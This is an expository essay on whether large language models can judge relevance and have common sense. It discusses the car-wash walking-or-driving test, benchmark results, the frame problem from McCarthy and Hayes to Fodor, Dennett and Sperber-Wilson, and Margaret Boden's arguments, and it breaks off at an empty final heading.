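# Whether statistical learning systems can understand relevance and have common sense

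## Statistical learning and the question of what it can grasp

Statistical learning systems are computer programs whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to data. Older AI programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. The best-known statistical learning systems today are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems can tell which facts are relevant to a question, meaning which facts could change the right answer. They also disagree about whether the systems have common sense, the everyday knowledge that adults expect of one another and apply without prompting.

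In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and all four recommended walking (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The user didn't state this, and almost no one asking the question would. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test by the firm Opper AI in which five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

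The mistake may show a general limit. On this view, the programs reproduce the association between short distances and walking in their training text without understanding what a car wash is for. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1936–2025) argued that artificial intelligence cannot judge relevance at all. The mistake may instead be an ordinary error that better training or instructions will remove.

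Both camps can find support in later results. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials when given one short prompt that imposed a structure on the reasoning, but in only 0 to 30% of trials when the same instructions were placed inside longer prompts. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the premise with figures that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. Yet when Wu and colleagues tested for the underlying fact without the task, models that had noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway could often supply it. They chose the items for their tendency to produce failures, so the percentages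 do not show how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and stronger models have come out since. The results suggest that the systems often had access to the missing fact, but that the wording around it determined whether it affected the answer.

### Rules written by hand, and weights fitted to data

Symbolic AI, the dominant approach for the field's first decades, stored knowledge as explicit statements and drew conclusions from them by logical steps. A programmer could handle the car wash problem with three statements: a car wash cleans only what is at the car wash, driving moves both the driver and the car, and walking moves only the walker. From these statements and the goal of a clean car, the program derives "drive", whether the distance is 50 metres or five kilometres, and anyone can trace the steps.

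The difficulty comes from the cases the programmer left out. The battery may be flat, the owner may have been drinking, or the car wash may send someone to fetch the car. Each case needs another statement, and a program with many statements needs a way to find the few that matter without checking all the rest, which is part of what philosophers call the frame problem.

A statistical learning system learns from examples instead of from statements that people write. It is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). Training changes the weights to reduce the network's error on examples.

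The smallest possible network has one weight, *w*, and its output is *w* times the input. Suppose *w* is 2, the input is 3 and the correct output is 9. The network outputs 6, so its squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w*, found by calculus, is 2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18, so raising *w* will lower the error. A training program takes a small step against the slope, say a hundredth of its size, so *w* becomes 2.18. The output is now 6.54 and the squared error about 6.05. Thousands of such steps over many examples bring the weight to the value that fits the data best.

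Large networks have billions of weights, and an algorithm called backpropagation finds the slope for all of them in one pass, working from the output back towards the input. The procedure is otherwise the same. After training, no line of the program states that a car must be present to be washed. If anything in the network serves the same function as that statement, it is spread across the weights, and researchers have to look for it by experiment. This means critics mostly have to test a neural network, whereas they could read a symbolic program's rules.

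### Predicting the next token, and the training that follows

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Most current models use a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens against one another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in a human-written text. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual token. This is about 0.69 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then uses backpropagation to adjust the network's weights to reduce this error, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. To generate text, the program draws a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and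 starts again.

Because a model's output is a set of probabilities, researchers can measure how strongly it favours one answer over another. Li and colleagues did this for the car-wash question with seven models whose weights are public. At a distance of 100 metres, six of the seven gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive", with average odds ranging from about nine to one to about a million to one. The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which does not require a car. In both cases the preference for walking fell with distance along a similar curve, but the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount. Someone who realised that the car had to come along would drive at any distance, whereas the six failing models switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and three kilometres. The unstated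 requirement was therefore one influence among others on these models' answers, and at short range the distance outweighed it.

Pretraining alone produces a program that continues text, good or bad. Developers therefore train it further, sometimes using human feedback. People compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. A second network learns from these choices to score every reply. The probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores, so a reply that scores two points higher than another should be preferred about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

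Another method uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass automatic tests. The model produces many attempts, often with long intermediate working, and a program checks each result. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

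Language models still produce one token at a time, but critics who say they only predict the next word, as many do, leave out part of what shaped the weights. Pretraining scores a model's predictions against existing text. Training on checkable tasks can do without such text, because it scores whether an attempt works. The update makes a successful attempt more probable even if nobody has ever written anything like it, and makes a failed one less probable even if it is fluent and typical. A token near the start of a proof can become more probable because it led to a valid proof several thousand tokens later. When Boden told the British Academy Review in 2018 that language programs used canned phrases or statistics about which words cluster together, she was describing systems that had not gone through this kind of training on any comparable scale.

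A network that reliably gives high probability to the right digits after "347 × 12 =", for problems absent from its training text, must perform some computation equivalent to multiplication. This does not show that the network understands arithmetic, but it does mean that nobody can infer a lack of understanding from the pretraining objective alone.

Training with rewards also improves some abilities more easily than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Human feedback helps with some of these tasks, but its score predicts what raters will like, and raters can like a confident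 answer that misses the point.

### Behaviour, understanding and consciousness

Arguments about statistical learning systems often conflate three questions: whether a system behaves as if it grasps what is relevant, whether its internal processes count as understanding, and whether it is conscious.

Behaviour can be measured, but one correct answer is not enough. A model that says to drive to the car wash may be responding to the need for the car, or it may favour driving whatever the errand. Li and colleagues separate these cases by changing the errand, since someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, for instance by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. A model's score is the rate at which it picks the cautious action when the requirement holds, minus the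 rate at which it picks the same action when the requirement is gone. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the cautious action every time the requirement held, but also in 18% of trials where the requirement was gone, compared with about 10% for human raters. Nine of the ten models scored below the raters' 0.867, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher, at 0.876. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test. On this evidence, the better models respond to unstated requirements nearly as selectively as people do, at least in short questions with two options.

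Li and colleagues explicitly make no claim about internal computation, which leaves open whether the system understands. A printed answer key would get full marks on all 100 pairs, but nobody would say it understands them. Some philosophers reply that the key would fail if the questions changed, and that understanding is just behaving correctly across a wide enough range of situations. Others require something more, such as a connection between the system's internal states and actual cars. A better score is stronger evidence of understanding on the first view, but may not be on the second.

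The dispute over relevance and common sense concerns behaviour and understanding. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question. A dog is presumably conscious but can't answer the car wash question, so failing it is no evidence against consciousness, and passing it is weak evidence for consciousness. Someone who argues that a machine cannot tell what matters because it feels nothing must also defend the premise that telling what matters depends on feeling.

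### What the strongest systems do in late 2026

The nonprofit METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert and fit a curve relating this time to a model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though the latter figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Press accounts of these results put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human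 working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months; Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, credits the figures to The Information. Another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to discover both the goal and the rules. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, of 3 September 2026, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, connecting software under which a model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The gap between the scores therefore comes largely from memory, and either score shows that a system can find out what matters in a small, unfamiliar world, although the games deliberately leave out everyday knowledge of the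 car-wash kind.

Results are weaker on less clearly defined work. Newsroom America relays that METR's staff found little or nothing useful in the evaluations that models designed for them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market only since 17 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in its own laboratory completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, with rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of programming. These rates do not divide simply between checkable work and work that requires judgement, since programming is generally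 easier to check than monitoring.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from OpenAI's data that its models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes, roughly a thirtieth of the length that benchmark trends imply. Lee suggests that such gaps arise because benchmark tasks are self-contained and well defined, whereas in a workplace it may be unclear what needs doing. Some failures may still be due to the people giving the instructions. Naam already adjusted the 16-minute figure upward to account for researchers setting the models ambiguous or unsolvable tasks.

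## The frame problem and what relevance is

A self-contained task comes with the relevant facts already picked out. In the 1960s, AI researchers learned how hard it is to make a machine pick them out when they tried to describe a robot's actions in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969. Philosophers later gave the same name to a much larger problem, and Margaret Boden's argument about relevance draws on this larger problem.

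### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that could prove, from written premises, that a plan would work. In one of their examples, a person looks up a telephone number and then dials it. The premises gave the effects of both actions but didn't rule out the person losing the telephone while looking up the number, so the proof failed. McCarthy and Hayes had to add a premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

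Researchers call such a premise a frame axiom, and a program needs a great many of them. Suppose a robot has 10 possible actions and its world has 20 properties, such as the colour of the table and whether the door is open. That makes 10 × 20 = 200 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes two properties, 20 of the pairs are changes. Each of the other 180 needs a frame axiom stating that the action leaves the property unchanged, for example, that painting the table doesn't open the door. With 20 actions and 40 properties, the number rises to 760. Gryz (2013) points out in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* that these axioms can also become false when the setting changes slightly. Lifting one block off another normally leaves a third block clear, but not if the move tips a fourth block onto it.

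People seem to manage with a single assumption, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. Someone who hears that a red chair has been moved to the garden will assume it is still red, but will drop that conclusion on hearing that it was dipped in blue paint on the way. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. Around 1980 several researchers therefore developed logics in which it can. McCarthy's version, circumscription, allows only those histories in which as little as possible changes.

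Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, found a simple story for which a rule that prefers histories with few changes gives the wrong result. A man called Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits a moment and shoots at Fred. In the expected history, the gun becomes loaded and Fred later dies. In another history, the gun becomes loaded, then becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason, and Fred survives. Both histories contain two changes, so the rule cannot choose between them and the program can't conclude that Fred is dead. People reject the second history because nothing happened that would unload the gun, but the rule depends only on the number of changes.

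Raymond Reiter's solution of 1991 ties every change to an action. For each property, the programmer lists all the actions that can make it true and all those that can make it false, and declares the lists complete. A single statement, called a successor-state axiom, then covers the property. If F is the property, *a* the action, *s* the situation before it and do(*a*, *s*) the situation after it, the axiom for any action that is possible in *s* reads:

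F(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes F false. In words, F holds after the action if and only if either the action makes it true, or it held before and the action does not make it false.

In the Yale story, loading makes "the gun is loaded" true, and waiting is not among the actions that make it false, so the gun is still loaded after the wait. Shooting a loaded gun at Fred makes "Fred is alive" false, so the only possible history is the one in which Fred dies. The robot with 20 properties now needs 20 successor-state axioms instead of 180 statements of non-change and 20 of change.

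The method depends on the programmer's guarantee that the lists are complete. If a bystander can quietly remove the bullets and the lists do not include this, the program will prove that Fred is dead when he is alive. For a fixed list of actions and properties, most specialists consider the logical problem solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as "more-or-less solved". Gryz is less convinced. He cites work that found a fault in every proposed solution, and asks why there are no thinking machines if the problem has been solved. His first point has some force for actions that overlap in time or have uncertain effects. His second is weaker, because even with a perfect solution to the logical problem, a robot would still have no way to decide which properties belong on its lists.

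### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used a story about three robots to show what the logical solution leaves out. Each robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room, where the battery is on a wagon with a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb comes out as well. R1 had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but it checked only whether its plan would achieve the intended result. It would have been saved if it had also inferred that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb out.

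The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes when it has just begun to prove that the wheels will make more revolutions than the wagon has wheels. Its reasoning is valid, but any action has an unlimited number of consequences, and a program that works through them in no particular order may take arbitrarily long to reach the one involving the bomb.

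So the designers build R2D1, which labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room until the bomb goes off, adding thousands of items to its list of things to ignore. R2D1 must derive and assess each consequence before labeling it, which is the work the labels were supposed to save. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky making a similar point, that adding axioms about relevance to a logical system leaves all the unwanted conclusions in place and adds more conclusions about their irrelevance.

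To survive, a robot would have to leave most of its information unexamined and pick out what it uses without going through the rest. Better information alone would not help. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions. It knows that the wheels will squeak with probability 0.7864 and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. Both figures are correct, but the robot can't tell from them that the second is the one that matters. Similarly, the models that Wu and colleagues tested often failed to use facts they had.

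Gryz varies the story to show why the designers can't just give the robot a fixed list of the facts that matter in a rescue. A change to one fact can alter which other facts are relevant. If the battery were lying on the floor, the robot could pick it up, and the bomb's position on the wagon would make no difference. If the air outside were at −100 °C, cold enough to disable the bomb, the robot could safely pull out the wagon. The temperature would then be decisive, even though no designer would have listed it.

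One approach in the 1970s was to give programs stereotypes of common situations, which Minsky called frames and the psychologist Roger Schank called scripts. Each stereotype tells the program what to look at and what to take for granted. Dennett grants that such programs do well in ordinary cases. But he argues that when events depart from the stereotype, the programs carry on like an insect repeating a fixed routine, and a designer has to add a patch by hand. Systems that learn from examples do not depend on a designer in the same way, but they may also fail when a situation merely resembles a common one. Researchers can test for this, and the car-wash question is one small example.

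### Fodor's version: any belief may bear on any other

Dennett's robots have to foresee the results of their own actions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the difficulty is not specific to action, because any new information can require a change to any belief. In an example from Chow (2013), *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, the result of tonight's football match is relevant to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge if the friend supports one of the teams and drinks heavily whenever that team wins. With suitable background beliefs, any two facts can be connected like this, however unrelated they seem, so nobody can specify in advance which parts of a person's knowledge a question might require. Fodor called reasoning with this feature isotropic.

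Perception, unlike general reasoning, can work from a small store of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The visual system doesn't use the measurement. A process restricted in this way can be fast because it has little to search, but restricting general reasoning would lose inferences like the one about the beer.

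Fodor concluded from this that general reasoning is not computation as he understood it, which responds only to the form of the particular symbols it is operating on. Whether a belief is relevant depends on how it relates to the rest of what a person believes. A computer could therefore be sure of finding what is relevant only by searching every belief, which would take far too long, whereas people find what is relevant quickly and fairly reliably.

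Critics such as the philosopher Richard Samuels reply that a process can search a large store quickly if it gives up the guarantee of finding everything. Web search engines do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an engine can find every indexed page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second. Unrestricted reasoning therefore need not be slow. But fast search does not explain relevance, because someone had already decided to look up bananas and mandolins. Chow illustrates this with the deliberately silly rule of considering only the top three items on your grocery list, whatever the question. A program that follows this rule will always finish in time but will almost never consider anything useful.

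Fodor also attacked the law of inertia, the principle that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge on or off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so the law holds only if one has first chosen sensible properties. Gryz answers that ordinary properties raise the same difficulty. The location of each elementary particle changes constantly, and nobody planning a rescue keeps track of it. He takes choosing properties to be another case of having to know what is relevant, which seems right.

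Some researchers think that the larger problem has little to do with the original. Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections to computational models of mind "merely superficially related" to one another. This is a fair complaint about terminology, since Reiter's axioms solve McCarthy and Hayes's problem but not Fodor's. But the question of how a reasoner finds what matters remains. Hubert Dreyfus thought that this question arises only for people who wrongly model intelligence as reasoning over stored facts.

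### Relevance as effect against effort

So far "relevant" has meant that a fact could change the right answer or action. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who study communication and cognition, instead define relevance in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996) as the usefulness of a piece of information to a particular individual at a particular time. Information has a cognitive effect when it allows the person to settle or revise beliefs, and processing it takes mental effort. Other things being equal, relevance increases with cognitive effect and decreases with effort.

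Their illustration is a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. You hold a ticket, and you receive one of three messages:

- (a) You have won $500.
- (b) You have won $10, $500 or $1,000.
- (c) Exactly one of these two statements is true: your prize is not $500; 49 is not the square root of 2207.

Message (a) is more relevant than (b) because it implies everything that (b) does, also tells you the amount, and is no harder to understand. It is more relevant than (c) because it leads to the same beliefs with less effort. To use (c), you have to check that 49 × 49 is 2401, which makes the second statement true. The first must then be false, so you have won $500.

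The two definitions can conflict. A fact buried in a thousand pages of accounts may determine whether a company is solvent. That fact is relevant in the sense that it changes the right answer, but it has little relevance in Sperber and Wilson's sense for someone with only five minutes. Chow uses "objective relevance" for a connection that exists whether or not anyone is aware of it. For example, the way objects fall on Earth was relevant to the motion of the planets before Newton discovered the connection. Tests of AI systems generally need the definition based on the right answer, because the tester has to mark the reply correct or incorrect. Sperber and Wilson's definition is more useful for explaining how a reasoner with limited time might find the facts that change the answer.

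Sperber and Wilson start from the fact that nobody can find the most relevant information by comparing everything available, because the comparison would take more effort than it was worth. A mind can instead follow the path of least effort: attend to what is easiest to notice, and interpret it with whatever comes to mind first. This can work in people because what comes easily to them tends to be useful. They readily notice sudden noises, moving objects and their own children, all of which tend to matter to them, and the sight of a snake brings to mind what they believe about snakes. Sperber and Wilson also offer an answer to what Fodor called Hamlet's problem, the problem of when to stop thinking. Several trains of thought compete for a person's limited mental resources. Those that keep producing effects receive more, and those that stop producing them fade out. The mind doesn't have to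 measure effect or effort to do this. It only has to be somewhat sensitive to whether each is rising or falling. Sperber and Wilson accept that this process will prolong some useless thoughts and drop some promising ones too early.

Fodor defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Someone who learns that the fridge is on can therefore infer that every particle in the universe is now a fridgeon, but this inference is not worth making because nothing further follows from it. Learning that some food is in the fridge is more useful, because it follows that the food will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences.

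Sperber and Wilson wrote the 1996 article in reply to Chiappe and Kukla, who argued that the theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defined it. Sperber and Wilson agree that it doesn't, but argue that Fodor set the problem up wrongly because he took rational thinking to require all the relevant evidence available. In their counterexample, you decide to cook osso buco for Granny because she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant that specialises in the dish and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. That is a reasonable way to decide, even though you did not go through years of further evidence about her tastes, including perhaps a remark that good veal is impossible to find nowadays. If rationality required all the evidence in your memory, it would be hard to say why it should not also require all the evidence in libraries and in other people's heads. A sensible standard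 weighs the value of more evidence against the time and effort needed to get it.

This is a good reply to the claim that people somehow take everything relevant into account, but a less complete explanation of how they pick out what is relevant as well as they do. The path of least effort leads to relevant facts only if a mind's attention and memory are already organized to make useful information easy to reach. Sperber and Wilson attribute this organization to evolution and learning, and acknowledge that they have no theory of memory.

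### Whether people solve the problem

In his article, Chow tries to stop the participants in this debate from talking past one another by distinguishing six problems that have gone by the same name.

| Version | What has to be explained or achieved |
|---|---|
| AI frame problem | Stating compactly in a program that most properties survive a given action |
| Update problem | Determining which beliefs new information affects |
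| Generalized relevance problem | Determining, out of everything that could bear on a task, what does |
| Computational relevance problem | Limiting what a system considers, so that it finishes in a reasonable time |
| Epistemological relevance problem | Considering mostly what is relevant, or knowing what is relevant |
| Representational relevance problem | Organising information so that the right items are within reach when a task needs them |

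The distinction between the computational and epistemological problems helps explain how the robots in Dennett's story fail. R1D1 and R2D1 fail the computational problem because they run out of time. R1 acts at once but overlooks the one fact that would have changed its plan. Shortcuts of the kind Samuels proposes would have saved the two slow robots from endless deduction, but would not have guaranteed that they considered the bomb.

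Chow argues that people do not solve the epistemological problem either. Often nobody can tell that one fact bears on another until someone has done the research, which is partly why science takes many people a long time and still goes wrong. Nothing suggests that people even try to make sure they have considered everything relevant in everyday thinking. They settle for judgements that are good enough. They forget things and overlook side effects, and many of their plans run into obstacles they could have foreseen.

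According to Chow, people do solve the representational problem. He compares memory to a large bookcase that someone is searching for a Sherlock Holmes story. If the books are arranged by author, a glance along the shelves will find Conan Doyle. If they are in random order, no search method will do well except by luck. Fallible shortcuts work when the information being searched is well organised, as human knowledge evidently is. Chow in effect names what Sperber and Wilson took for granted, but he does not explain how human knowledge comes to be well organised. His account also leaves open whether training could organise the information in a neural network well enough for shortcuts to work there.

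Chow defines the epistemological problem as considering *mostly* what is relevant, which people often do. But when he denies that they solve it, he switches to a stricter requirement, that they miss nothing relevant, which no one meets. His conclusion holds only for the stricter requirement. Even so, it means that a critic cannot show that AI lacks something people have by pointing out that it sometimes overlooks a relevant fact. The critic would have to show that AI does so more often than people do, or in cases where people would not.

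### Ignoring what is stated and supplying what is not

The two requirements in Chow's argument correspond to different abilities. One is to keep irrelevant facts from affecting the answer, and the other is to think of relevant facts that nobody has mentioned. Dennett describes people as combining both, ignoring most things but noticing when something they have been ignoring starts to matter.

A puzzle that Dennett takes from McCarthy shows how much the second ability involves. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't exclude one. When he hears the proper solution, he objects that the boat may leak, that it may have no oars, or that a sea monster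 may swallow it. Everyone else assumes, without being told, that the boat floats and has oars and that there is no bridge or monster. They also revise these assumptions at once if they hear that there is a bridge. McCarthy called the difficulty of getting a program to do this the qualification problem. He and Hayes had already met it in 1969 in their example of a telephone call. The call can fail because someone has torn the page out of the directory, the directory has a misprint, or the line is down, and the list of possible reasons has no end.

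A system can be good at one task and bad at the other. A program that used only the premises needed for its first plan would rarely be distracted, but it would repeat R1's mistake. If it instead considered every possible complication, it would take account of the bomb, but also of the sea monster. A test that measures only one of the two abilities can therefore give a high score to a system that is useless in practice.

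The car-wash question combines the two tasks, because a model must disregard the stated distance and supply the unstated requirement that the car be there. A wrong answer alone does not show which task caused the error, but two altered versions of the question would help. In one, the user asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash and gives no distance, so a model only has to supply the missing requirement. In the other, the user says that the car must be at the car wash and that it is 50 metres away, so a model only has to disregard the distance. A model could pass both versions and still fail the original, which would mean that it can do each task separately but not both together. The measurements by Li and colleagues, in which a short distance outweighed the need for the car, fit this pattern for at least some models.

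## Margaret Boden's argument

Margaret Boden argued that machines cannot tell what matters in this way, and that human-level AI is therefore far off. After studying medicine and philosophy at Cambridge, she taught philosophy at Birmingham and then studied psychology at Harvard, according to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025). In 1965 she became a lecturer at Sussex, where she was later the founding dean of a school that combined AI with psychology and philosophy. Her history of cognitive science, *Mind as Machine* (2006), fills two volumes and about 1,300 pages. She died on 18 July 2025, according to Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden*.

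Boden wrote in the first chapter of her introduction to AI, published in Polish as *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2020), that the mind can be seen as a set of virtual machines. She meant patterns of information processing that run in parallel on the brain, much as programs run on a computer. Her doubts about AI did not come from a belief that minds lie outside science.

That book came out in English in 2016 as *AI: Its Nature and Future*, and again in 2018 as *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*. It contains her longest account of her argument about relevance (page numbers below refer to the 2016 edition). She had already made the argument in *Human-level AI* (2015), a public lecture in Cambridge on 19 June 2015, and in *Artificial Creativity* (2015), an article for MIT Technology Review that October.

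### From relevance to common sense

Boden argues that using language, making plans and doing creative work all require judgements of relevance, and that judging relevance is a conceptual version of the frame problem. On pages 43–44 of the book she holds that a program can avoid this problem only where all the consequences of every possible action are known. Discussing language and creativity on pages 60–67, she grants that search engines and programs based on text statistics weigh relevance in a sense, but denies that they understand what they are weighing. She concludes that AI lacks common sense and that human-level AI is not in sight.

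A standard formula from information retrieval illustrates how a program can weigh relevance without understanding. To score a page for a search word, the program multiplies the number of times the word occurs there by ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Practically every page contains "the", so its factor is close to ln 1 = 0 and it adds almost nothing to the score. If one page in 1,000 contains "blackberry", the factor is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a page with five mentions scores about 35. The formula is good at finding pages that mention blackberries, but it gives a page about BlackBerry phones the same score as a page about the fruit if both use the word equally often.

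If a program can weigh relevance to some extent without understanding, Boden's conclusion needs the further premise that such weighing fails on everyday human matters. This premise is empirical, and many failures supported it in 2015, but it has to be checked again whenever the programs change. If common sense is instead defined as requiring understanding, no test result could refute the conclusion, but the conclusion would no longer predict that a program will make a mistake.

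### Her examples

According to an eyewitness report on Calum Chace's blog, Boden's first example in the Cambridge lecture was about two blackberry pickers. A young man can pick 30 pounds in a day and a young woman can pick 20. An AI will say that they will pick 50 pounds on a joint trip, while adults will smile and say that it may be a good deal less. The book has the same example with different numbers. Adding the numbers assumes that the two rates are fixed, but an adult realises that the couple might spend some of the time on romance instead. The question doesn't mention this possibility, and the two numbers suggest addition, much as "50 metres" suggests walking in the car-wash question.

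The book takes two further examples from Watson, the IBM program that beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for the anatomical oddity of an Olympic gymnast. Watson answered "leg", which was the right part of the body, but it overlooked the oddity, which was that the gymnast was missing a leg.

Another clue asked for two disciples of Jesus whose names are both among the ten most popular for babies and end in the same letter. Watson correctly gave Matthew and Andrew. One of the human champions first thought of James and Judas, then rejected the pair because Judas did not seem a popular baby name. Boden held that Watson could not have made that judgement. In one sense it could, since a table of popular names would rule out Judas. But a person who knows that Judas betrayed Jesus can rule out the name without a table, and would also expect that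 no bank will name itself after him. The example is therefore better evidence of how Watson reached its answers than of which questions it could answer.

In the lecture Boden also told a joke that her young granddaughter loved: "What do you call two robbers in an underwear shop? A pair of nickers." To "nick" is British slang for to steal, and "a pair of nickers" sounds like "a pair of knickers", or women's underpants. The girl enjoyed adults' mock-shocked laughter but did not understand the joke, and Boden said that an AI system could not understand it either. The comparison shows that repeating a joke is no evidence of understanding it, but is weaker support for the claim that a machine will never understand, since the girl presumably would in a few years. According to Chace, some of the audience were unconvinced, and a vigorous debate followed.

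The article in MIT Technology Review is about creativity, and its main example is a disc jockey. A DJ makes no new music but puts familiar pieces into unfamiliar orders, which Boden called combinational creativity. The value of the result depends on how apt the choices are, meaning whether they bring up associations that listeners would not have thought of themselves. In the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby", the harsh cellos reinforce the sadness of lyrics about lonely people. A good DJ might follow it with a sickly-sweet song and let the audience enjoy the irony. Boden wrote that Pandora, a music-streaming service, could not do this, because computers lack semantic understanding and literary knowledge. But Pandora is a weak test case because it is meant to play more of what a listener already likes, so its failure to produce ironic contrasts would not show whether a system built for that purpose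 could.

In 2018 Boden gave the British Academy Review a similar example from football, the goal David Beckham scored from inside his own half in 1996. Programs could already write match reports, but she doubted that any of them could see what was special about that goal or find the language to describe it. A program writing the report would have all the facts, but it would need to recognise which of them was worth writing about.

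### A description, a forecast and a question of principle

Boden made three claims in these texts, and each needs a different kind of evidence. She described the AI systems of about 2015, forecast how far AI would get, and took a position on whether human-level AI is possible at all.

Boden argued that AI could not judge relevance and that its successes were narrow. In *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*, an interview with her publisher, Oxford University Press, she said that there were many computer intelligences, each confined to a specialist task. Parts of this description were already in dispute. The abstract of her Cambridge lecture lists computer vision among the obstacles to human-level AI, and Chace reports that she told the audience that computers could recognise animal faces only from the front. Several listeners objected that systems at Google and Facebook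 already recognised them from every angle.

Her forecast was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human intelligence. According to the abstract, AGI "isn't on the horizon" and may never be achieved. In Chace's account, she thought that people who expected it within the next century would be disappointed. She told her publisher that computers would certainly become more powerful and store more data, but that this would not be enough, because human-level AI would require a complete theoretical understanding of human psychology.

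Boden told the same interviewer that AI could equal human intelligence in principle, because there is "nothing magical about the mind/brain" and computers could conceivably simulate how it works. She thought it probably would not do so in practice, because the project was too difficult and too expensive. In the book she left open why relevance is so hard for machines. The reason might only be the enormous complexity of the task, or it might be that relevance is rooted in the human form of life, meaning the activities and needs that people share.

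A test of a new system can refute Boden's description, and it can also weaken her forecast, particularly if the system succeeds using an approach she thought insufficient. It cannot refute her position on what is possible in principle, because that position already allows that machines might succeed.

### Whether the premises hold

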